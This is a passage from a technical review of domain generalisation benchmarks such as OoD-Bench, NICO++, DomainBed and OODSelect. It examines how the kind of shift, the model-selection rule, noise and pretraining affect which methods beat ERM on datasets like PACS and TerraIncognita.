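The large gains of IRM and VREx under correlation shift also come entirely from Coloured MNIST. Average accuracy across CelebA and NICO is 79.7% for ERM, 79.4% for VREx, 79.4% for IRM and 79.3% for GroupDRO. Ye and colleagues conclude that current methods are still largely vulnerable to spurious correlations.

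Results on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, give some further support for the division between correlation shift and diversity shift. The dataset's estimated correlation shift is 0.49 and its diversity shift is 0.01. RSC, the best method under diversity shift, scored 28.3% on it, below ERM's 32.4%.

### Other explanations for the pattern

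The two groups differ in more than the kind of shift. Their tasks range from finding tumours to naming 65 kinds of household object. Most of the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, but those for NICO and Coloured MNIST were not. Total distance also varies, since even within the first group the estimated diversity shift runs from 0.17 to about 1. The results therefore do not show that methods change rank when distance is equal.

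The most serious difference is in how Ye and colleagues selected the models. They used validation images from the training domains for PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita, images from the test domain for Coloured MNIST and CelebA, and images from a separate domain for Camelyon17 and NICO. For IRM on Coloured MNIST, this choice matters more than anything else. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that its accuracy on the reversed domain is 65% when the model is selected using images from the test domain and 10% when it is selected using images from the training domains.

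Camelyon17 and NICO are the only two datasets from different groups with the same selection rule, and the pattern disappears on them. RSC beats ERM by 0.2 points on Camelyon17 and 2.2 points on NICO, while VREx trails ERM by 0.6 points on both. The standard errors on NICO are around 2 points, so a modest effect could still exist.

Later benchmarks have used a single model-selection rule for all datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) selects every model with training-domain images. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) selects models with test-domain images on every dataset, and its results still differ between the two kinds of shift. Its method beat ERM on all the real photo datasets but did notably worse on Coloured MNIST.

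The starting network may also matter more than the method. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) started from a large model pretrained on images and text. Its method beat every method in OoD-Bench by more than 20 points on NICO and by about 10 on PACS.

### Covariate shift and concept shift in NICO++

A more common division is between covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in the label for a given input. Zhang, He and colleagues measured both in *NICO++*. Their measure of covariate shift, $M_{\text{cov}}$, is half the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' theorem, if disagreement between two classifiers means the share of examples they label differently.

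For concept shift, they compare the labelling rule of the training data, $f_{\text{tr}}$, with that of the unseen domain, $f_{\text{te}}$. They measure how often the rules disagree on the training images and on the unseen images, and call the smaller figure $M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$ and the larger $M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}$. They prove that a model with training error $\epsilon_{\text{tr}}$ has a test error within these limits:

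$$M^{\max}_{\text{cpt}}-M_{\text{cov}}-\epsilon_{\text{tr}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{te}}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{tr}}+M_{\text{cov}}+M^{\min}_{\text{cpt}}$$

The last two columns of the table give these limits for a model with no training error.

| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift (min–max) | Lowest test error | Highest test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.325 | 0.434–0.537 | 21.2% | 75.9% |
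| NICO++ | 0.338 | 0.152–0.192 | 0% | 49.0% |

The two datasets have nearly the same covariate shift, but PACS has almost three times the concept shift. Zhang and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should have a large covariate shift and a small concept shift, so that the task is difficult but solvable. *Ego4OOD* (2026) applies the same principle to first-person video.

However, the estimates for PACS cannot be taken literally, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's ERM models had an average error of 14.3% on it, below the supposed minimum of 21.2%. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues estimate each labelling rule with a trained model. A model trained on photographs may misclassify a sketch of a horse, and the error then counts as concept shift even though people would label the horse the same way in both domains. The estimate of covariate shift is probably too low, since a good network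 can tell photographs from sketches almost perfectly.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) describes diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, but in practice the measures of diversity and correlation shift in OoD-Bench don't match the measures of covariate and concept shift in NICO++. In OoD-Bench, Ye and colleagues compare labels only where the features of both domains overlap. In NICO++, Zhang and colleagues also count disagreement on images unlike anything in the training data, so their concept shift includes part of what OoD-Bench calls diversity shift. This may explain why PACS has a high concept shift in NICO++ but no correlation shift in OoD-Bench.

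The NICO++ dataset, which has photographs of 80 kinds of object in various surroundings, allows a better test of the link between shifts and methods. Zhang and colleagues split it in two ways. In one split, the same surroundings can be linked to one class in training and another in testing, which creates spurious correlations. In the other, the most common surroundings are not linked to the label.

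| Method | With spurious correlations | Without | Difference from ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.19% | 78.01% | |
| StableNet | 77.37% | 78.19% | +3.18 and +0.18 |
| RSC | 75.20% | 75.76% | +1.01 and −2.25 |

StableNet, which reweights the training images to weaken correlations between features, helps mainly when there are spurious correlations. This supports the idea that the kind of shift affects which method does best, especially since the images in both splits come from the same dataset. But RSC beats ERM with spurious correlations and loses to it without them, the opposite of what OoD-Bench would lead us to expect.

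The same method, trained on the same data, can also be more accurate on one test domain than on another. ERM's accuracy was 82.3% on the grass test domain and 72.4% on the dim-light one. IRM and GroupDRO scored almost the same as ERM on both.

### Why invariant features are neither necessary nor sufficient

We cannot tell which part of a model fails from the kind of shift alone. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues split the error on unseen domains into four parts by keeping the representation fixed and training new final layers on it with labels from those domains. For example, a model might misclassify 2% of training images and 30% of images from unseen domains. A new final layer trained only on the unseen domains might misclassify 10% of their images, and one trained on all the domains might misclassify 15% of them.

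| Part of the error | How to calculate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training set underfitting | Error on the training domains | 2% |
| Test set inseparability | Increase with the best final layer for the unseen domains | 10% − 2% = 8% |
| Training–test misalignment | Increase when one final layer must suit all domains | 15% − 10% = 5% |
| Classifier non-invariance | Increase with the model's actual final layer | 30% − 15% = 15% |

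The parts add up to 30%. In this example, better use of the existing features could halve the error, but no final layer could bring it below 10%.

Galstyan and colleagues also measured invariance by testing how well a simple classifier could identify an image's domain from its features. On a version of Coloured MNIST where each domain has its own random colours, the classifier couldn't tell the training domains apart under any method, including ERM. It could still identify the unseen domain, where the error was usually above 80%. The features separated the digits well within each domain, so nearly all the error came from the last two parts. With a suitable penalty weight, one method made the features invariant across all domains, and its error fell to 9%.

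On Camelyon17, by contrast, features from different hospitals became harder to tell apart during training, but features from the unseen hospitals also became less useful for finding tumours. Inseparability was the largest part of the better models' error, and greater invariance was not associated with lower error.

Galstyan and colleagues tested whether good results require invariance by freezing the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels and training only the final layer. A classifier could easily use these features to tell the hospitals apart, so they were not invariant. Yet ERM's error on the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. The experiment shows that a model can work well on a new hospital without invariant features. It does not prove that invariance was harmful, because pretraining could account for much of the gain.

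In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes, invariance was also neither necessary nor sufficient for maintaining accuracy. Moving both classes 2 units parallel to the boundary did not affect accuracy, although a second classifier could have identified the domain 84% of the time. When the classes swapped places, accuracy collapsed even though the overall distribution of the features stayed the same.

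Under a stricter condition, that each class has the same distribution of features in the training and unseen domains, a model that makes no training errors also makes no errors on the unseen domains. But a DG method can enforce this condition only among the training domains.

### Learning to choose a method

If different shifts suit different methods, we might predict the best method from the training data. In *OOD-Chameleon*, Jiang and Teney (2024) trained a small network to do this. The five candidate methods were ERM, GroupDRO, oversampling rare groups, undersampling common ones, and logit adjustment, which makes the classifier leave a wider margin around rare groups.

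Jiang and Teney created 720 small tasks from CelebA by choosing which photographs to include. In one type of task, the label is whether a person's mouth is slightly open and the spurious feature is lipstick. The training sets had 200, 500 or 1,000 images and varied in the balance of the labels, the balance of the spurious feature and how often the two agreed. They ran all five methods on each task and recorded each method's error in the group where it was highest, such as people with lipstick and closed mouths. They counted a method as suitable if this error was within 5 points of the lowest achieved by any of the five.

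The selector was trained on 80% of the tasks. Its inputs were the size of the training set, the three kinds of imbalance and a measure of how easily a network can learn the spurious feature. On the remaining tasks, it chose a suitable method 75.0% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a random choice. It did so 80.6% of the time on MetaShift, a dataset of images of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors that was not used to train it. The table shows the average worst-group error with a pretrained ResNet-18.

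| Choice of method | CelebA tasks | MetaShift tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Always ERM | 57.8% | 47.1% |
| Always GroupDRO | 52.5% | 45.0% |
| Always undersampling | 49.8% | 40.1% |
| Learned choice | 47.7% | 39.0% |
| Best method for each task | 44.9% | 36.4% |

The learned choice beats undersampling, the best fixed option, by only 2.1 and 1.1 points. Undersampling alone therefore gives most of the improvement over ERM, and adapting the method to the task adds the rest.

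A decision tree was nearly as accurate as the network on CelebA, choosing a suitable method 73.1% of the time. Its readable rules favour undersampling for severe shifts when there is enough data, logit adjustment for large shifts with few images, and ERM or oversampling for mild shifts. When Jiang and Teney inferred the labels for the spurious feature by clustering the images, the selector's accuracy on CelebA fell only slightly, from 75.0% to 73.2%.

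The selector addresses a narrower problem than is usual in DG. Every group in the test data normally also appears in the training data, though it may be rare, so the selector does not cover a new drawing style or hospital. The methods it chooses from do not include IRM, VREx or DANN, and the main tasks have two classes and one spurious feature with two values. Jiang and Teney state that the selector is not guaranteed to choose well for shifts unlike those it learned from, and they leave tests on real-world shifts to future work.

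Researchers in numerical optimisation also train models to choose algorithms, and their results give some reason for caution. *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models* (2026) found that a selector trained on a benchmark with one dominant algorithm typically just learned to favour it, in one case choosing it 96% of the time. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) instead compares the internal circuits of models already trained with ERM, IRM or DANN. This avoids predicting a method's behaviour from a description of the data, but it requires training all the candidates first.

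## Leave-one-domain-out tables: real differences, noise and pretraining

Matching a method to the kind of shift makes sense only if the differences between methods are real. The strongest reason to doubt this is that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, using their DomainBed software and experiments, found that ERM does as well as specialised methods.

### How DomainBed compares methods

The first version, from July 2020, covers nine methods and seven datasets. For each method and test domain, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight, and trained models with each. They set aside a fifth of each domain's images to choose among the models. They ran the entire study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, training 45,900 networks in total. Each ± figure is a standard error over the three repeats,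 so it reflects chance in both the search for settings and the training.

They chose among the models in the three ways described earlier for Coloured MNIST. When they used images from the test domain, they checked only the final version of each of the 20 models, because unlimited access would amount to training on the test data. The table shows average accuracy over all seven datasets. CORAL, one of the nine methods, matches the means and covariances of the features across the training domains.

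| Images used to choose the model | ERM | Best other method | Lowest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training domains | 67.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) | 65.5% (GroupDRO) |
| From held-out training domains | 63.8% | 64.7% (MMD) | 61.1% (CDANN) |
| From the test domain | 68.9% | 69.4% (MMD) | 68.2% (DANN) |

No method beat ERM's average by more than one point, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reached the same conclusion in their 2021 version. They suspect that ERM did so well because they used a larger network than most earlier work, tuned it carefully and randomly altered the training images. The alterations included changing the colours and converting a tenth of the images to greyscale, which may imitate some of the differences between domains. They add that the same techniques might also improve some of the specialised methods.

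However, an average over seven datasets can hide large differences on individual datasets, because a seven-point gain on one dataset raises the average by only one point. Rotated MNIST and Coloured MNIST also barely separate the methods. With models chosen on training-domain images, every method scored between 97.9% and 98.1% on the first and between 51.5% and 52.0% on the second.

A method's gains on some datasets can also cancel out its losses on others. Mixup trains on blends of two images from different domains, with the labels blended in the same proportions. It scored 1.5 points higher than ERM on OfficeHome and 1.7 higher on TerraIncognita, but 1.4 lower on PACS and 1.6 lower on DomainNet, a large dataset with six domains that range from photographs to quick doodles. Its overall average was 0.1 points higher than ERM's.

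However, some methods are less accurate than ERM. On DomainNet, GroupDRO averaged 33.7% and ERM 41.2%, each with a standard error of 0.2 points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the gap.

### PACS, one domain at a time

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, reprint DomainBed's 2021 results for PACS by test domain.

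| Method | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| IRM | 84.8% | 76.4% | 96.7% | 76.1% | 83.5% |
| GroupDRO | 83.5% | 79.1% | 96.7% | 78.3% | 84.4% |
| DANN | 86.4% | 77.4% | 97.3% | 73.5% | 83.7% |

DANN beats ERM by 1.7 points on paintings and loses to it by 5.8 on sketches, so its average deficit of 1.8 points is a poor guide to either result. Of the 14 methods in the 2021 results, ERM ranks first on cartoons and twelfth on paintings.

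We cannot tell from the table whether methods change rank between test domains equally far from the training data. Nobody matched the four test domains for distance, and each column also has a different training set. If DANN really is worse on sketches, the reason could be that sketches lie further from the other three domains.

Differences in percentage points are also hard to compare between an easy domain and a difficult one. IRM trails ERM by 0.5 points on photographs and 3.2 on sketches, but the relative increase in errors is similar, at 18% on photographs (3.3% against 2.8%) and 15% on sketches (23.9% against 20.7%). The choice of measure can't explain why DANN's results differ between domains, because DANN makes fewer errors than ERM on paintings and more on sketches.

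### Two versions of the same experiment

The 2020 version of DomainBed has different results for the same methods on the same dataset, which gives a rough check on how reliable the table is.

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2020 | 88.1% | 77.9% | 97.8% | 79.1% | 85.7% |
| ERM, 2021 | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| DANN minus ERM, 2020 | −2.2 | +2.0 | −0.2 | −3.9 | −1.1 |
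| DANN minus ERM, 2021 | +1.7 | −3.4 | +0.1 | −5.8 | −1.8 |

ERM's average accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy fell by 3.4 points on paintings and rose by 2.9 on cartoons. DANN was less accurate than ERM on paintings in the first version and more accurate in the second, while the reverse was true on cartoons. Sketches are the only domain where DANN is substantially less accurate than ERM in both versions.

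We could not have predicted the reversal on paintings from the 2020 error bars. To compare two methods with standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, we can divide the gap between their accuracies by the combined error, $\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}$. On paintings, the standard errors were 0.1 points for ERM and 0.5 for DANN, so the gap of 2.2 points was more than four times the combined error.

Three repeats give a very rough estimate of the error. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one estimate in ten is less than a third of the true value, and ERM's 0.1 may well be one of those. Pooling the errors of all nine methods gives a more stable estimate of about 0.8 points per method on paintings and 2.1 on sketches. With these pooled errors, the 2020 gap on paintings is only twice the combined error. DANN's deficit on sketches is 1.3 times the combined error in 2020 and, assuming similar noise, twice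 the combined error in 2021. The deficit appears in both versions, which makes it more credible, but the evidence is still only moderate.

ERM's drop of 3.4 points on paintings is about three times the pooled combined error, so a change in the experiment's set-up probably contributed. Whether chance, the set-up or both caused the changes, the ranking on paintings depended on something other than the methods' objectives.

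We can extend the check to all nine methods by calculating the rank correlation between the two versions.

| | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, 2020 and 2021 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.82 |

These correlations are imprecise because they cover only nine methods, but the ranking by average accuracy was much more stable than the ranking on any one domain. CORAL and ERM had the two highest averages both times, and CDANN had the lowest. This supports the sceptical view that many of the rank changes from one PACS column to the next are noise, which averaging partly removes.

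The instability also affects how much new methods appear to improve on ERM. Yeom and colleagues' method, RC-Align, scored 89.8% on paintings, which is 5.1 points above ERM's result from 2021 but only 1.7 above its result from 2020.

### How tuning changes the ranking

Differences between methods can also come from how researchers choose the models. In the 2020 results, when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose models using images from the training domains, GroupDRO scored 72.1% on sketches and ERM 79.1%, a gap six times the combined error. When they chose using images from the test domain, GroupDRO scored 80.6% and ERM 80.4%. The search had therefore produced good GroupDRO models, but they did not find them when they chose by accuracy on the training domains.

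DANN's results on paintings also depend on the choice. It trailed ERM by 2.2 points with training-domain images and by 1.4 with test-domain images, but led by 2.8 when the researchers held out one training domain at a time.

Twenty random trials per method may also favour ERM, which has fewer settings to get right. For IRM, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew the penalty weight from a range of 0.1 to 100,000. Only about three of the twenty draws fall in each tenfold interval, and a trial with a good penalty weight also needs a suitable learning rate and a suitable time to switch on the penalty. DANN has several extra settings, including a separate learning rate for its domain classifier. A method that loses to ERM after 20 trials might do better after 200, although a user who can run only a few trials would have the same difficulty.

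The penalty weight can matter far more than the choice of method. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026) proposes MESSI, which splits part of a network into six "experts" and matches features only between the domains that each expert handles. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues varied the weight of the matching penalty on one PACS split.

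| Penalty weight | Accuracy of a classifier guessing the training domain | Accuracy on the test domain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.01 | 89.5% | 91.7% |
| 1 | 75.5% | 84.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 16.1% |

At a penalty weight of 10, predicting either the domain or the class from the features is barely more accurate than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time for three domains and 14% for seven classes. Compared with no penalty, the best weight raises accuracy by 2.5 points and the worst lowers it by 73.

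The same method can also score differently when different research groups test it. RSC, which hides the most predictive features during training, originally scored 83.4% on sketches and 87.8% on average, as quoted by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's own tests, it scored 78.2% and 85.2%, according to the figures Yeom and colleagues reprint. The 5.2-point difference on sketches is nearly as large as the one between DANN and ERM.

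### ERM and IRM in 2026

Nguyen and colleagues also publish PACS results by domain with error bars, averaged over three random seeds. ERM and IRM are almost equal on photographs and 6 points apart on sketches. The paper does not say whether the ± figures are standard errors, as in DomainBed, or standard deviations between runs. If they are standard deviations, the standard errors are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. The last two columns show each gap relative to the combined error under each reading.

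| Test domain | ERM | IRM | Gap | If ± is a standard error | If ± is a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 86.2 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 0.6 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.5 |
| Cartoons | 76.0 ± 0.7 | 74.5 ± 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Photographs | 95.9 ± 0.4 | 95.8 ± 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sketches | 77.1 ± 0.9 | 71.1 ± 0.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 9.1 |

With three runs per method, a gap has to be about 2.8 times the combined error to pass a conventional 5% significance test. The gap on sketches and the smaller one on paintings pass easily under both readings. The gap on cartoons passes only if the figures are standard deviations. IRM makes 26% more errors than ERM on sketches but only 2% more on photographs, so the gap isn't smaller on photographs just because they are easy.

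These calculations assume that both methods were tested under the same conditions, which is doubtful. Nguyen and colleagues describe their baseline results as "reported or reproduced", meaning that some come from earlier publications. Their ERM results for the four test domains of TerraIncognita are identical to DomainBed's from 2020, including the error bars, but their IRM results differ. IRM averages 38.7% on TerraIncognita in their table and 47.9% in DomainBed's, where it was slightly ahead of ERM. If the PACS results also come from different experiments, part of the 6-point gap may reflect differences in tuning or software, which error bars from repeated runs within one experiment don't measure.

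The gap has also varied over time. On sketches, ERM led IRM by 0.6 points in DomainBed's 2020 results, 3.2 in 2021 and 6.0 in the 2026 table. On photographs, it led by 1.1, 0.5 and 0.1 points in the same three tables. These figures are for models chosen with training-domain images. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one training domain at a time to choose models instead, in 2020, IRM led on sketches by 0.9 points. Only the two later tables therefore support the claim that IRM does much worse on sketches than on photographs.

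### Differences that recur

Results on OfficeHome are more consistent between DomainBed's two versions than results on PACS, with a rank correlation of 0.66 or higher on each of OfficeHome's four domains. But the ranking of methods on OfficeHome depends little on the domain, so the average describes it well. Among the nine methods, Mixup and CORAL take the top two places on all four domains in the 2021 version and on three of the four in the 2020 version. Mixup beats ERM on every domain in both versions, by 0.8 to 2.4 points.

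TerraIncognita, the camera-trap dataset, has the clearest example of an advantage confined to one domain. Its four locations are labelled L100, L38, L43 and L46.

| Mixup minus ERM | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | +9.8 | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.4 | +1.7 |
| 2021 | +9.8 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −1.8 | +1.8 |

In 2020, Mixup's lead at L100 is more than four times the combined error, and the lead is the same size in 2021. At the other three locations the two methods are close, with Mixup slightly behind at L46 in both years. The average gain is almost 2 points, but none of the four locations shows a gain of that size, so the average could mislead someone predicting the gain at a new location.

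Tuning explains part of Mixup's lead on L100. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used images from L100 to choose the 2020 models, ERM improved more than Mixup and the gap narrowed to 5.2 points. The remaining gap is about 2.5 times the combined error. The camera locations have no distance measurements either, so this is good evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the domain, but not that it differs between equally distant domains.

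### What pretraining adds

In the PACS table, accuracy differs more between domains than between methods. All 14 methods in the 2021 results score between 96.4% and 97.6% on photographs, and between 73.5% and 80.0% on sketches. Distance to the three training domains explains this difference poorly because it leaves out the pretraining data, which is most of what the network has learned from.

DomainBed's networks for PACS are pretrained on ImageNet, whose standard training set has about 1.28 million photographs. When the PACS photographs are held out, the paintings, cartoons and sketches add at most 8,321 images, less than 1% of all the images the network sees. The network has therefore already trained on many photographs of dogs and horses, though not on the held-out ones. A distance measured only from the paintings, cartoons and sketches leaves out this pretraining, so photographs are classed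 as unfamiliar.

Adding ImageNet to the training data before measuring the distance would only partly solve the problem. The network is trained on ImageNet first and PACS afterwards, and training on PACS can overwrite some of what it learned from ImageNet. A dataset's influence therefore isn't proportional to its size, and it may differ between methods, since a strong penalty can change the pretrained features more than ERM does.

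Yeom and colleagues also list accuracies for PACS-MLT, a version of PACS with very uneven class sizes. These results give a rough idea of how much ImageNet pretraining makes up for a missing domain. ERM reaches 95.8% on sketches, which is plausible only if the models trained on images from all four domains.

| ERM | Paintings | Cartoons | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS-MLT | 96.8% | 97.0% | 98.9% | 95.8% |
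| Domain held out (DomainBed, 2021) | 84.7% | 80.8% | 97.2% | 79.3% |
| Difference | 12.1 | 16.2 | 1.7 | 16.5 |

Leaving out a domain appears to lower accuracy by 12 to 17 points for drawings and paintings but by less than 2 for photographs. The two experiments use different training and test images, so the exact figures mean little, but we'd expect this contrast if a model already learns most of what it needs for photographs from ImageNet. The contrast also fits the gap of 14 to 18 points between paintings and photographs in the 2022 experiment.

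Some photographs remain hard to classify even after pretraining. VLCS and TerraIncognita contain only photographs, but in the 2021 results ERM's accuracy ranges from 64.3% to 97.7% across the VLCS domains and from 35.7% to 56.9% across the TerraIncognita domains. The highest figure is for Caltech, whose photographs show prominent objects against plain backgrounds. A camera-trap picture with an animal half hidden at its edge is probably much less like a typical ImageNet photograph, so similarity to the pretraining data depends on more than whether an image is a photograph or a drawing.

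High accuracy also leaves little room for methods to differ. When ERM misclassifies only 2.8% of photographs, no method can beat it by more than 2.8 points. Equal scores on photographs may mean that pretraining was already enough for the task, so they are weak evidence that two methods would do equally well on an unfamiliar domain.

The choice of starting network can change ERM's accuracy more than most specialised methods do. Nguyen and colleagues list results for ERM with ResNet-50 and with DeiT-S/16, a newer type of image network also pretrained on ImageNet.

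| ERM | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.8% | 66.6% | 47.2% | 41.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 86.2% | 72.2% | 42.0% | 47.3% |
| Difference | +2.4 | +5.6 | −5.2 | +5.7 |

DeiT-S/16 is better on three datasets but about 5 points worse on TerraIncognita, so even the ranking of starting networks depends on the test data. The results on NICO suggested that pretraining on images together with text can have a larger effect.

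Comparisons that ignore the starting network can overstate how much a new method helps. MESSI averages 90.9% on PACS, 7.1 points more than ERM with ResNet-50. Switching ERM to DeiT-S/16 accounts for 2.4 of those points. Adding MESSI's experts, but training them only to classify, raises the average by another 2.9 points, to 89.1%. MESSI's additional training terms add the last 1.8 points, which is about 2.4 times the combined error if the ± figures are standard errors.

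### Tests with more domains and other kinds of data

PACS provides at most three training domains, which may be too few to separate the methods. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on a version of Coloured MNIST in which domains differ in the rotation of the digits and in how reliably colour predicts the label. They varied the number of training domains from 3 to 17 while keeping the total number of training images fixed. In the test domain, colour was unrelated to the label.

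| Training domains | CORAL, penalty weight 1 | CORAL, penalty weight 500 | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| 9 | 72.0% | 64.9% | 75.3% |
| 17 | 69.4% | 59.8% | 73.5% |

With three training domains, all the models do about as well as guessing, so a benchmark of that size would show no difference between them. With 17, the two CORAL models are almost 10 points apart. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline after nine domains to the growing difficulty of finding features that match across all of them. Each domain also supplies fewer images as the number of domains rises, which may contribute to the decline.

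They also used iWildCam, a collection of camera-trap photographs covering 182 species and 243 training locations. The score is F1, which penalises both missed animals and false alarms, averaged so that rare species count as much as common ones. GMoE and OMoE are earlier methods that also divide a network into experts.

| Method | New photographs from familiar cameras | Photographs from new cameras | Difference |
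|---|---|---|---|
| GMoE | 47.3 | 26.7 | 20.6 |
| OMoE | 47.3 | 28.0 | 19.3 |
| MESSI | 51.1 | 33.2 | 18.0 |

MESSI beats OMoE by 5.2 points on new cameras and by 3.9 on familiar ones. Most of its advantage is therefore a general improvement in recognising animals, and only about 1.3 points are specific to new locations. Even that difference is uncertain, because the table has no error bars and does not include ERM.

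Gains have also been small outside image recognition. In a 2026 evaluation of classifiers that detect malicious prompts, DG methods changed the aggregate score by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. They were meant to close a gap of 8.4 points, and the best method closed about a twelfth of it.

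## Subsets of a single test domain that its overall accuracy hides

Accuracy on one test domain is also an average over hundreds or thousands of images. The best reason to think this average is enough to rank models is *accuracy on the line*, the pattern in which models with higher accuracy on the training distribution also have higher accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports this pattern across a wide range of shifts, based on training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks.

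"Accuracy on the Line" (Miller et al., 2021) plots each model's accuracy on new examples from the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted test set. It first transforms both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, which spreads out values near 0% and 100%. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on a newly collected test set that imitates it, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variance. For satellite images from later years, it accounted for 98.4%. Changing a model's settings, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

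If the pattern holds, the most accurate model on the training domains is also the most accurate elsewhere. Miller and colleagues conclude this only for shifts where the two accuracies fall along a line, and they found exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one.

### Why the size of a shift may not affect the ranking

Miller and colleagues also offer a theory of the pattern, based on two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. In the new domain, the centre $\mu$ becomes $\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1, the other centre is its mirror image, and the standard deviation becomes $\gamma\sigma$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, the two accuracies then satisfy

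$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{new}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{train}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is the same straight line for every model. The second depends on how far the random shift moves the classes towards or away from that model's boundary. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any given boundary, so this term is small, typically about $1/\sqrt d$ times $\beta/(\gamma\sigma)$. With $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, the values in Miller and colleagues' simulation, a model with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9% and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%, so their order stays the same.

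The random movement can therefore increase the distance between the domains without changing the models' ranking. But this argument requires the direction of the movement to be unrelated to what the models have learned. If the shift acts on a feature that some models rely on more than others, the second term can be large and differ between models.

### How OODSelect searches a test domain

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, tested whether the line also holds within parts of a test domain. Here is a made-up example in which it does not, with three models that recognise animals at a new camera location.

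| Model | Accuracy on training domains | Daylight images (70% of test domain) | Infrared images (30%) | Whole test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 50% | 57.0% |
| B | 85% | 75% | 40% | 64.5% |
| C | 90% | 90% | 30% | 72.0% |

The methods rank in the same order by accuracy on the whole test domain as on the training domains, but in the reverse order on infrared images. A would be more accurate than C overall at a location where more than 60% of the images were infrared.

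Real datasets rarely have labels for such groups. Salaudeen and colleagues' method, OODSelect, searches for them using only the models' right and wrong answers:

1. Train many models on the training domains, varying the architecture, the settings and whether the network is pretrained. The number ranged from 710 to 4,200 per dataset.
2. Measure each model's accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. For every test image, record which models classify it correctly.
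3. Fix a subset size $S$ and look for the $S$ test images that minimise the correlation, across models, between accuracy on the training domains and accuracy on the subset.
4. Calculate the correlation again for models that played no part in the search. The search uses 60% of the models, another 20% help to choose its settings, and the last 20% provide the reported result.

There are far too many possible subsets to try them all, so the search gives each test image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent:

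$$\min_{s}\;\mathrm{corr}\big(a,\,b(s)\big)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $a$ lists the models' accuracies on the training domains, and $b(s)$ lists their weighted accuracies on the test images, both after the probit transform. The second term keeps the total weight close to $S$.

### How large the subsets are

Salaudeen and colleagues treat a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal of the usual pattern. The table shows the largest subset with a reversal in each of seven test domains. The last column gives the correlation for a subset of the same size made up of the images misclassified by the most models.

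| Test domain | Subset size | Correlation, whole domain | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset | Correlation, hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| VLCS, LabelMe photographs | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 | −0.23 |
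| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 | 0.92 |
| TerraIncognita, L46 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 | −0.22 |
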